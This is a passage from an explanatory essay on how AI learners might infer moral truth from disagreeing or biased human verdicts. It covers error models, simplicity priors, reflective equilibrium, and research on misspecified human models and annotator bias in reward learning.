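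If there is one moral truth about Ann's choice, either the sixty or the forty are mistaken, so at least 40% of the verdicts are errors. The people who made those errors may still be reasonable. Two careful historians may disagree about who started a war even though at most one can be right.

*Pluralists* think there are several genuine values, such as loyalty to a friend and the ability to pay one's own rent, and some think that in some cases no fact ranks one above another. If so, both groups might have given acceptable answers. A learner can represent this view with a third hypothesis, like the earlier one on which ideal observers are evenly divided. It need not accept every answer, since someone who thinks Ann may break her promise purely to upset her friend could still be mistaken.

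*Relativists* think a verdict is correct only relative to some standard, often that of the judge's culture. On their view, if the sixty and the forty belong to different cultures, the learner should infer a separate answer for each group and never pool their votes. But it would then have to count approval of slavery as correct by the standards of a society that approved of it, unless applying those standards consistently would rule slavery out.

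Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to stop treating people's verdicts as the truth. They argue that, except in extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, and that there is no neutral way to combine their answers. Combining answers by majority vote can even produce contradictions. Suppose three people agree that Ann would be wrong if and only if she made a binding promise and her need for money doesn't excuse her from keeping it. The first person accepts both conditions, the second accepts only that she made a binding promise, and the third accepts only that her need doesn't excuse her. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also concludes that Ann would not be wrong.

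| | Was the promise binding? | Does her need fail to excuse her? | Would she be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent with one another, but the majority's three answers are not. A learner that took the majority vote on each of the two reasons would condemn Ann, while one that took the majority vote on the verdict would not.

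This is a good argument against using majority votes as an answer key. It doesn't show that there is no right answer, since votes about the causes of a war could produce the same kind of contradiction. Snoswell and colleagues sometimes make the weaker claim that people lack *access* to moral truth. Even if that is true, a learner can still be uncertain about a hidden moral fact, as it would be about anything else it can't observe.

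One proposal is to judge a system's moral competence by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Only 10 of 69 papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict. These criteria are a better test than agreement with a crowd. But somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and in a slaveholding society most people would have put approval of slavery well inside it.

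In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov consider AI systems that learn from crowdsourced moral judgments, from human ratings of their answers, or from a written list of principles. They argue that none of these methods gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept the system's controversial decisions, either as likely to be correct or as politically legitimate. In the case of Ann, the forty could fairly ask why sixty strangers should be better judges of promises than they are, and who gave those strangers the right to decide.

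Who is right and whose view should prevail are separate questions. If sixty annotators disagree with forty, a learner might have excellent evidence that the sixty are right and still have no authority to impose their view. It might also follow the result of a fair vote even when its evidence suggests that the result is wrong. An error model can help answer the first question. The forty deserve a say, but that doesn't make their disagreement evidence that they are right.

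### Are shares of opinion degrees of confidence?

Some designers weight a moral theory by the share of people who support it, without modeling error in people's judgments. If 60% of people support a theory, the system treats it as if it were 60% certain. Szabo and Modgil (2026) start from this practice in *Accounting for Context* but argue that the weights should change with the situation, because people give their opinions about simplified cases.

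Szabo and Modgil give the example of a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a room full of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient in another room. Suppose 60% of people want the robot to do whatever has the best consequences, and 40% want it to follow the rule of helping anyone in immediate danger. The robot has little time and can't reliably predict whether the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of the consequentialist view by 0.1 when assessing the insulin room. The two weights become 0.06 and 0.40, or 0.13 and 0.87 when scaled to add up to one.

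The insulin also scores 1 under the consequentialist theory and 0 under the rule-based theory, while the patient scores 0 and 3. Multiplying each score by its theory's weight and adding the results gives the insulin 0.13. The patient's room keeps the original weights, because the robot can be sure of saving one life there, and gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. So the robot saves the patient, as it would have done without the adjustment, when the insulin would have scored only 0.6.

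Szabo and Modgil prove that such adjustments can make a system reject an option that scores highest under *every* theory. In their example, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under one theory, and 4 and 3 under another. But if the theories' weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room, the insulin totals 2.2 and the patient 2.61, so the robot goes to the patient.

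They compare this to a puzzle about admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had higher success rates within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. They think the reversal in the robot's case shows the limits of methods that ignore context. A simpler explanation is that the method depends on where each theory sets its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, it still prefers the insulin by one point, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin. Unlike admission rates, moral scores may have no natural zero, and a robot's choice of whom to save shouldn't depend on an arbitrary one.

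The starting weights are also questionable as degrees of confidence. A 60/40 split can make the majority's answer almost certain if the judges err independently, or leave the learner close to even odds if each group is repeating a single source. Giving the majority 60% of the weight could be a fair way to share influence, but the split alone doesn't determine how likely either side is to be right.

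## How should judgments be weighed against simple principles?

The methods so far have mostly taken moral questions one at a time. A principle such as "always save the greater number" answers many questions at once, and it will usually conflict with some of people's verdicts. We then have to decide whether the principle or the verdicts are mistaken. Statisticians make a similar decision when they fit a line to scattered measurements. The more error they expect in the data, the more they rely on their prior beliefs, which often means preferring a simple line. In ethics, this approach favours simple principles when people's verdicts are unreliable. But the conclusion then depends heavily on those prior beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether moral truth is likely to be simple.

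### Fitting a curve

Suppose that y always equals x, and that someone who doesn't know this measures y four times. The third measurement is too high.

| x | True y | Measured y | Best straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Not measured | 4.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | Not measured | 5.6 | −15 |

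The cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all four points, including the mistaken one. The straight line has only two and misses every point, but it predicts the next two values far better. The cubic is an example of *overfitting*, which means matching the data so closely that a theory copies their errors.

Hanson treats intuitions as data points and sets of moral principles as the curves fitted to them. Each hypothesis combines a set of principles with an error model. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis is more probable the more plausible it was beforehand and the better it predicts the intuitions. If errors are large, it is hard to tell whether an odd intuition reveals an exception to a principle or is a mistake. Hanson concludes that the larger we expect the errors to be, the more we should prefer simple principles.

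In Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, we adjust principles and judgments until they fit one another, but the method leaves open which to revise when they conflict. Hanson thinks of this process as a kind of curve fitting, which explains how people with the same intuitions can end up with different theories. Someone who strongly favours a principle from the start and expects large shared errors in the intuitions will keep the principle, while someone who has no preference for simplicity and expects few errors will keep nearly all the intuitions.

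Hanson's aim differs from Rawls's, however. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, points out that Rawls offered his method mainly to describe people's moral outlooks, and set aside whether those outlooks were correct. A theory that describes a slaveholding society's outlook should include its approval of slavery, but a theory of moral truth may have to treat that approval as an error.

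### Does this work if ethics is a priori?

Beckstead takes curve fitting in ethics literally, not as an analogy. One objection is that scientific methods don't apply to ethics because it is *a priori*, meaning we investigate it by thinking rather than observing.

Beckstead doubts that ethics is a priori, but replies that the same reasoning would work even in mathematics. Suppose we suspect that every differentiable function (roughly, one whose graph has a definite slope at every point) is also continuous (its graph has no gaps), but we can't prove it. We have a test of whether a particular function is continuous, but it gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If the errors are independent and we run the test a hundred times on one function, about 80 positive results will make us almost certain that the function is continuous. But if the test always makes the same mistake about certain functions,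 repeating it won't help, and we will have to rely more on what we already believed.

This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't explain where a figure like 20% would come from in ethics. Mathematicians could find the test's failure rate by running it on functions for which they already know the answer, but ethics has no comparable set of known answers.

### Two counterexamples against a simple theory

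Under a simple moral theory, we should always save the greater number of people. A more complex theory adds the exception that we must not use someone's death as a means of saving others. Suppose people judge that it is wrong to push a man into the path of a train to save five others, and wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five. The complex theory agrees with both judgments and the simple theory with neither. Suppose also that the theories agree about every other case the learner has seen, and that the learner starts out favouring the simple theory by 10 to 1.

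If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, each is 19 times as likely under the complex theory as under the simple one (0.95/0.05). Two independent verdicts then favor the complex theory by 19², or 361, to 1. This outweighs the prior odds of 10 to 1 for the simple theory, leaving the complex theory favored by about 36 to 1. If the error rate is 30%, the two verdicts favor the complex theory by only (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, to 1, so the simple theory remains more probable. The theories are equally probable at an error rate of about 24%.

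The verdicts may also share a source of error. Perhaps people dislike the thought of attacking someone with their own hands, whether or not doing so is wrong. If both verdicts must be right or wrong together, the second adds no evidence, and the pair counts for only 2.3 to 1.

| Error model | Evidence for the complex theory | Result if the prior favours the simple theory 10 to 1 | Result if it does so 2 to 1 |
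|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent | 361 to 1 | Complex, 36 to 1 | Complex, 180 to 1 |
| 30%, independent | 5.4 to 1 | Simple, 1.8 to 1 | Complex, 2.7 to 1 |
| 30%, shared | 2.3 to 1 | Simple, 4.3 to 1 | Complex, 1.2 to 1 |

With the weaker prior, the complex theory wins under all three error models. So a designer who knew the error rate exactly would still have to decide how strongly to favour simplicity.

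### How much can one counterexample prove?

Philosophers sometimes reject a theory because of one striking counterexample. They may argue that a theory can't be more plausible than its least plausible implication. Beckstead agrees that a theory can't be more *probable* than anything it implies, but points out that evidence for the theory is also evidence for the implication. Suppose the odds for a simple theory are 10 to 1, and a verdict against it comes from a process that is right 60% of the time. The odds fall to about 6.7 to 1. The theory is still 87% likely to be true, so the verdict is at least 87% likely to be wrong.

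Beckstead recommends judging a moral theory by how well it handles whole classes of cases. Several different kinds of counterexample are much stronger evidence against a theory than many variations on one counterexample, because judgments about the variations may share an error.

A single counterexample can still be powerful if it reveals an implication that the theory's supporters never intended, in a case where people have firm opinions. Beckstead's example concerns *average utilitarianism*, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. Derek Parfit imagined a hell in which people suffer greatly, and a second hell with the same people plus many others who suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism ranks the second hell as better because its average well-being is higher. People may have liked the theory because they value quality of life over the number of lives, but they were probably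 thinking of good lives. Hardly anyone doubts that adding miserable lives makes things worse, so a learner should assume a very low error rate for this judgment.

### Overfitting in philosophy

Williamson (2023) warns in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* against *error-fragile* methods, in which a single mistake can do lasting damage. Philosophers use such a method if they abandon a theory for good after one counterexample. Asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because many verdicts come from *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that people everywhere share and that can lead them to the same mistake. In *Heuristics*, Williamson compares such misleading cases to fool's gold.

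A large enough set of verdicts will include some mistakes, even if each verdict is reliable. If fifty verdicts are each 95% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one is wrong. A theory that matches all fifty is therefore probably wrong about at least one case.

Williamson thinks simple theories help us find these mistakes. In the table of measurements, the straight line is furthest from the third point, the mistaken one, while the cubic doesn't reveal any error. Williamson's examples come mainly from parts of philosophy other than ethics. In a review of his finished book, *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Greco (2025) describes case studies in metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language.

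In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers applies the idea to ethics, using Immanuel Kant as an example. Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but he also accepted that husbands were superior to wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reasoned, but shows how such a view could result from overfitting. People around Kant saw nothing wrong with unequal marriages. Kant's general principle implies that they were mistaken, so a theorist who trusted their opinion would have to add a special clause about husbands. That clause would lead to further errors, such as approving of unequal incomes.

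A preference for simplicity could help a learner in a slaveholding society in the same way. Suppose a principle against holding innocent people captive fits the society's other verdicts, but the society's approval of slavery requires an exception. If the learner assumed that people made their errors independently, a thousand approvals would overwhelm any reasonable prior. But if it treats them as one shared verdict with a 30% chance of error, they favour the exception by only 2.3 to 1. With prior odds of 10 to 1 against such exceptions, the learner would then favour the view that slavery is wrong by about 4.3 to 1. However, this prior would count equally against justified exceptions, such as one that allows killing in self-defence.

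Scientists often guard against overfitting by fitting a model to part of their data and testing its predictions on the rest. Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data for this, or could decide which cases to hold back. A more serious problem is that the test can't detect a shared bias. Kant's contemporaries would probably have accepted unequal incomes as readily as unequal marriages, so the clause about husbands would have predicted the held-back judgments very well.

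Powers prefers to choose the cases more carefully, first fitting theories to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of moral evaluation. The rule "harm one person to save many" generates both Switch and Push. Powers is less sure that it generates Frances Kamm's *Tractor Case*, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the diverted train would hit one person, which would stop the tractor. Powers suggests that perhaps we shouldn't revise a theory that gives a bad answer here. But diverting the train also harms one person to save several, so the rule seems to cover this case. A learner could keep the case and assume a higher error rate, since people may well be worse at judging complicated stories.

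### What is left if intuitions are very noisy?

In *Minimal Morality*, Hanson asks what we should believe if we expect very large errors in our moral intuitions. He suggests relying on the simplest pattern in them, which is that it's usually fine to do what you want if nobody else cares. If you drop a pencil and want it back, you should pick it up. From millions of cases like this, Hanson infers that an outcome is better the more each person wants it, which leads him to the economist's standard of efficiency. He thinks this standard also explains many ordinary moral rules. For example, lying is usually bad because liars tend to gain less than the people who believe them lose.

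Very noisy intuitions on their own can't support this conclusion. As the error rate approaches 50%, the posterior approaches the prior, so someone who began by thinking that only pleasure matters would still think so, and a moral sceptic would still be a sceptic.

Judgments about trivial cases, such as whether you may pick up your pencil, could still matter, because millions of weak but independent judgments can add up to substantial evidence. But judgments only help us choose between theories that disagree about them, and nearly every moral theory permits picking up your pencil. One reader of Hanson's post objected that these aren't moral cases.

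The hard cases are those where people want incompatible things. Efficiency lets one person's gains outweigh another's losses, and cases where only one person cares about the outcome provide no evidence for or against that. Hanson also appeals to rules about lying and killing, but those intuitions count for little too when errors are very large. So most of what is distinctive about his conclusion comes from the prior. The prior would also have to settle whose wants count, a question slaveholding societies got wrong.

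### Why should moral truth be simple?

Beckstead acknowledges that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply sceptical about using simplicity to choose between moral theories, and doesn't try to answer them. *Particularists* such as Jonathan Dancy go further and deny that there are any true universal moral principles. If they are right, a learner that strongly favours simple principles will tend to explain away the verdicts that could have corrected it.

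Drawing on work by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, Williamson argues that simple theories tend to make better predictions because they copy fewer of the errors in the data. His argument doesn't require the world to be simple. It gives a learner good reason to use a simple theory when data are few and noisy, but not to think that the theory is ten times as likely to be true.

Powers accepts that a useful moral model may be false, and would use simplicity only to break ties between models that are otherwise equally good. In the example with the two counterexamples, this would mean starting from nearly even odds, and the complex theory would end up more probable under all three error models.

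It is also hard to say which theory is simplest. Scientists often count a theory's adjustable numbers, but Williamson notes that this is only a rough guide. A wave with three such numbers can sometimes fit the same data as a cubic curve with four, but the wave would be a bizarre choice without some other reason to expect one. In ethics, "always obey the king" is simpler than most theories philosophers take seriously. A sensible prior must therefore include more than simplicity. Beckstead adds background knowledge and "basic hunches", though those hunches may contain the same biases as the judgments they are supposed to correct.

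### Are principles more reliable than cases?

People have intuitions about principles as well as cases, and McPherson notes that which we favor affects which theories succeed. Giving priority to plausible general principles makes it easier to defend theories based on consequences and harder to defend complicated principles like Kamm's.

Peter Singer, whom Hanson quotes, thinks our intuitions about particular cases probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. But our judgments about general principles have origins too, and Beckstead considers both kinds of judgment less reliable than most people believe. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments on order effects gave slight evidence that judgments about principles are more stable than judgments about cases, though a stable judgment can still be wrong.

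A learner needn't give priority to either judgments or simple principles. It can assign an error rate to each, as long as it doesn't count a principle's appeal twice, once in the prior and again as an observed judgment.

Anthropic takes a similar approach, without the numbers, in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. It wants Claude to treat moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open empirical ones, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when only thinking about ethics, but if a conclusion seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share, Claude should take this as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. In curve-fitting terms, Anthropic is assuming a low error rate for the most widely shared judgments. This is a sensible protection against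 clever but mistaken arguments, though less so against mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

### Would everyone reach the same theory?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath worry that people who start with different judgments could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still disagree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter explored this in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) with a computer simulation of ten people. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A person's principle consists of a central case and a limit on how much other cases can differ from it. With five features, there are 128 possible principles, excluding those that accept every case or none.

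The simulated people consider one case at a time. When an intuition conflicts with their principle, they can change the central case, change the limit, ignore the intuition, or come back to the case later. Each person eventually reaches a principle that fits all their judgments.

People who began with different principles usually still held different principles at the end. Even those who began with the same principle often diverged, more so when they had more intuitions. People mostly agreed only when they shared almost everything, including the order in which they considered the cases.

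A learner that uses Bayes' rule avoids some of these problems. The simulated people never reclassified a case, so their early choices restricted their later ones, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same result regardless of the order of the verdicts. Many of the simulations also used random intuitions, which had no pattern to discover. Adding a pattern helped, but only when people had few intuitions.

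Some critics of reflective equilibrium want to filter people's initial judgments more strictly than Rawls's conditions for considered judgments do. In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that it is better to assess doubtful judgments during the process than to ignore them from the start. A learner can do this by assigning doubtful judgments a higher error rate.

Two learners with different priors will come to agree if they have the same error model, neither has ruled out the truth, and they see enough informative and independent verdicts. If the verdicts share errors, the learners may continue to disagree. Suppose one learner favours the simple theory by 10 to 1 and another favours the complex theory by 10 to 1. Both think that all verdicts against using people as a means share one source of error, with a 30% chance of being wrong. However many of these verdicts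 they collect, the first learner will still favour the simple theory by 4.3 to 1, and the second will favour the complex theory by 23 to 1.

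## What happens when the learner's model of error is wrong?

A wrong error model may do little harm if most people give the right answer, but if most people are mistaken, it can make the learner certain that the majority is right. Learners with different error models may never agree, even if they start with the same priors and the true moral theory is among their hypotheses. A learner can't tell from people's verdicts alone which error model is right, because any moral theory will fit the verdicts given a suitable account of people's mistakes. Every remedy therefore needs some assumption that doesn't come from the verdicts.

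### Separating values from mistakes

Ben's can of anchovies could mean that he wants anchovies and chooses well, or that he wants tuna and chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching Ben can't settle which explanation is right, however long we watch. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's values into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would turn those values into that behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person values. Even if Ben brought the can back and complained, this wouldn't settle the question, because some planner would produce that behaviour too, whichever fish he wanted.

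As a result, whatever a system designed to help Ben does, there is some set of values that fits his behaviour and by which the system falls short of the best possible result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Scientists often deal with such problems by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. By this measure, three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible.

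| What the person values | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Acts this way regardless of values |
| Doing exactly what they do | Always picks the action they value most |
| Avoiding exactly what they do | Always picks the action they value least |

Each absurd explanation needs only a description of the person's behaviour and a little extra code. A realistic explanation also has to describe the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for wine or chocolate. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour the absurd explanations. It also can't distinguish a realistic explanation from its opposite, in which the person has the reverse values and plans so as to frustrate them, because reversing the values and the planning barely lengthens the program.

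The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these results hold only for languages that can express simple operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal arguments for their conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. The point about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Yet people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour.

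### The same problem with verdicts

For moral verdicts, the moral facts replace values and the error model replaces the planner. In the imaginary society where 10% of people condemn slavery, at least two explanations fit the verdicts equally well.

| Explanation | Wrong practices condemned | Acceptable practices condemned | Predicted condemnation of slavery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge well, and slavery is acceptable | 90% | 10% | 10% |
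| People are too lenient, and slavery is wrong | 10% | 1.1% | 10% |

People may be lenient only about practices that benefit them. If they were equally lenient about everything, their verdicts on other practices would help the learner. Selective leniency makes the problem harder than choosing between the mirror images in the three-judge calculation, where one firm belief about torture was enough, because people can be right about torture and still be wrong about slavery.

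Preferring simple moral principles doesn't solve the problem either. In the previous section's example, the society's approval of slavery was an exception to a principle that fitted its other verdicts. The learner has to add this exception either to the moral theory ("except for slaves") or to the error model ("people judge well, except about slavery"), and the full explanation is about the same length either way. Simplicity favoured the view that slavery is wrong, but only because the designers had already allowed for shared error.

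*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a closely related result about annotators who compare language models' answers. Annotators may favour an attribute unrelated to quality, such as length. The method estimates each annotator's bias and the quality of the answers together. We can learn from the votes how biased the annotators are relative to one another, but not how biased they are on average. If we raise the estimated quality of every long answer and lower every annotator's estimated bias towards length by the same amount, all the predictions stay the same.

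The same thing happens with moral judges. Suppose three judges have log-odds of −3, −2 and −1 of condemning a practice. Each row of this table predicts exactly those log-odds.

| How wrong the practice is | Biases of the three judges |
|---|---|
| −2 (acceptable) | −1, 0 and 1 |
| 0 (borderline) | −3, −2 and −1 |
| 3 (wrong) | −6, −5 and −4 |

Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on answers that ended with a signature, using simulated annotators who favoured certain kinds of names. Ordinary training raised the share of answers with a favoured kind of name from half to 96%, and their method removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in length that ordinary training caused.

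To do this, the researchers had to choose a value for the average bias, which the votes do not determine. They kept the attribute as common as it was before training, and suggest that one could instead set a target, such as an even split. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative. The choice is easy for signatures, because hardly anyone thinks a name makes an answer better, but there is no comparable neutral rate for condemning slavery.

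### How much harm does a wrong model do?

Suppose a learner assumes that judges are right 70% of the time, but 55% of people condemn an act that is acceptable. After a hundred verdicts, 55 against the act and 45 for it, the learner favours "wrong" by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If 45% had condemned the act instead, the learner would have favoured "not wrong" by the same odds. In both cases the learner mistakenly assumes that only 30% of people condemn an acceptable act, but this leads it to the wrong conclusion only in the first. With a thousand verdicts in the same proportions, the odds would be more than 10³⁶ to 1 in either case.

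In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove a general result of this kind for learners with unlimited data. A learner that wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model will still identify the best options if people have some chance of choosing every option and are most likely to choose the best ones. For verdicts, this means the right answer must be the most common one, though the learner can be badly wrong about how common it is and still reach the right conclusion. This condition fails in the society that accepts slavery, because the most common verdict there is wrong.

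Learning how all the options compare is harder. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can still succeed with the wrong value of β, but only if people's choices otherwise fit the model and the true β is the same for every choice. Suppose 90% of people condemn a minor, familiar wrong, and 60% condemn a grave but unfamiliar one that they find hard to imagine. A learner that assumes one β for both will conclude that the minor wrong is worse. But if the true β were 2.2 for the minor wrong and 0.1 for the grave one, the grave one could be four times as bad.

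Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of people can lead to a large error in the inferred values. For actions that vary continuously, such as how hard someone presses a pedal, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values are very different from those the learner infers. However, the construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the learner observed, which would be a strange coincidence in real life.

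Their more encouraging result requires behaviour to be *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some value increases, it must not become more likely again as the value increases further. Then, on average,

squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence measures how far people's actual behaviour is from the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes between different values. Improving the model therefore tightens the limit on the error.

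The guarantee can be weak for yes-or-no verdicts. If people follow the Boltzmann model and the learner considers only cases where people are almost evenly split, 2/c is about 8. If it also considers values of βΔV up to 5, where 99.3% of people agree, 2/c is about 300. The limit on the error is then much looser, because verdicts hardly change when agreement is that high, even if the wrongness of the act changes a lot.

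Hong and colleagues had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. When the researchers' model assumed less perfect piloting and came closer to the players' real behaviour, it gave better estimates of where the players were trying to land. The researchers could confirm this because they knew where the landing pad was. Without a similar check on moral truth, designers can't tell whether a change to their error model has made it more accurate.

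In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of values fits the data best, which is rarely true. They prove that for the Boltzmann model, and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred values. A slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future can also make the inferred values almost unrelated to the real ones.

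These results may be less serious in practice than they sound, because Skalse and Abate measure error by comparing how two sets of values rank possible ways of behaving, regardless of how much better one way is than another. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like someone with the opposite preference. Confusing the two counts as the largest possible error, though serving the wrong drink would hardly matter. In the slavery example, however, the learner makes a large error about something that matters enormously.

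### When a bias is informative

If a learner knows how people go wrong, it can learn more from their mistakes than from perfect behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show this with simulated people. In one test, a car has to merge into traffic, and a learner tries to work out the driver's preferences, including how much they care about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead does much the same thing whatever their preferences are, so the learner finds out almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the preferences, compared with 0.3% for the far-sighted one.

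Biased moral judges can be informative in the same way. Suppose an unbiased judge would condemn a moderately wrong practice 98% of the time and a gravely wrong one 99.9% of the time. This judge's condemnation hardly helps to distinguish the two. A very lenient judge might condemn the moderately wrong practice 18% of the time and the gravely wrong one 82%, so this judge's condemnation favours "gravely wrong" by about 4.5 to 1.

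The learner gets this benefit only if its model of error accounts for the judge's leniency. Otherwise, it will treat the judge's frequent approval of the moderately wrong practice as evidence that the practice is acceptable. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating systematically biased people as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But modelling the right type of bias was often enough, even if the learner had its size wrong.

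### Adjusting β for each answer

Horter, Markham and colleagues tested a way of using such knowledge in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. For each comparison between two answers, a language model estimates the probability, D, that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of two tests, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with a 20% probability of bias therefore had a β of almost 1, and one with a 60% probability had a β of almost 0.

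The researchers used two collections of questions designed to bring out biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model to answer the questions.

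| Share of correct answers | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 41% | 42.4% |
| After training with a fixed β | 9% to 10% | About 1.7% |
| After training with a varying β | 49.2% | 67.6% |

With a fixed β, the language model learned to give the biased answer nearly every time. With a varying β, it did better than before training, even though three quarters of the labels were wrong. On the BRU test, which had only 21 questions, this improvement was not statistically significant. On CogBias, the method still reached 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one.

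β has to depend on which answer the annotator chose. When the researchers based it only on whether the *question* was likely to cause bias, accuracy on BRU fell back to 9.4%. Both answers to a question then had the same β, so the majority answer still won. When biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one, the correct answer wins only if each biased label's β is less than a third of each correct label's.

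Much of the improvement therefore depended on the language model that detected bias. On CogBias, this detector was more than 85% accurate for 21 of the biases, and the trained model's answers to questions about each of these improved by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four other biases, the detector's accuracy was below 55%, and the answers improved by at most one point.

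### Would this work for moral questions?

Part of the method would carry over. A language model could flag verdicts that seem to depend on a question's wording or that come from judges who profit from the practice being judged. Designers could then lower β for those verdicts without deciding whether the practice is wrong.

But Horter and colleagues needed known answers at several stages, and disputed moral questions don't have them. For CogBias, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the language model scored the wrong way round, and reversed its scores for those. They chose the values of θ and k that best separated correct answers from biased ones on another set of questions. Without known answers, they also couldn't have seen that the method had worked.

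Designers could calibrate the method on moral questions they feel sure about, but they would then have to assume that a bias looks the same in disputed cases. The results for the four undetected biases suggest that the method would not correct a moral bias that the language model didn't recognise. It could also make matters worse. A language model trained on the writings of a slaveholding society might well flag condemnations of slavery as sentimental, and the method would then discount the judgments of the minority who were right.

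Lowering a verdict's β weakens it as evidence but never reverses its direction. If the learner is comparing the hypothesis that slavery is wrong by some amount with the hypothesis that it is acceptable by the same amount, each condemnation raises the log-odds of "wrong" in proportion to its β, and each approval lowers them in proportion to its own. If 90 people approve and 10 condemn, and the condemnations have a β of 1, the verdicts favor "wrong" only if the approvals have an average β below 1/9.

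| β of each approval | Condemnations minus approvals | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 90 = −80 | Not wrong |
| 0.12 | 10 − 10.8 = −0.8 | Not wrong |
| 0.10 | 10 − 9 = 1 | Wrong |

The conclusion depends on a difference in β too small to measure. If all 100 people approved, even a β of zero would only leave the learner with its prior. An error model with a term for bias, as in signal detection theory, can also represent a tendency to approve regardless of the moral facts.

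### What the other remedies assume

Researchers have proposed several other ways of dealing with an uncertain error model. Each needs help from outside the data.

| Remedy | What designers must assume |
|---|---|
| Learn errors and values together | The type of bias, and its average size |
| Change the conditions and watch the response | Which responses show bias |
| Watch people improve | That their errors fade |
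| Keep several error models | Which models to include, and how plausible each one is |
| Widen the uncertainty | Which hypotheses to rule out, and how bad each mistake would be |

*Learning errors and values together* works best when designers already know what kind of error to look for. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on many similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge. The earlier model of self-interest provides such knowledge for moral verdicts. Ferrara and colleagues' result implies that designers must also specify the average bias. The self-interest model did this by assuming that biases from opposite stakes cancel out.

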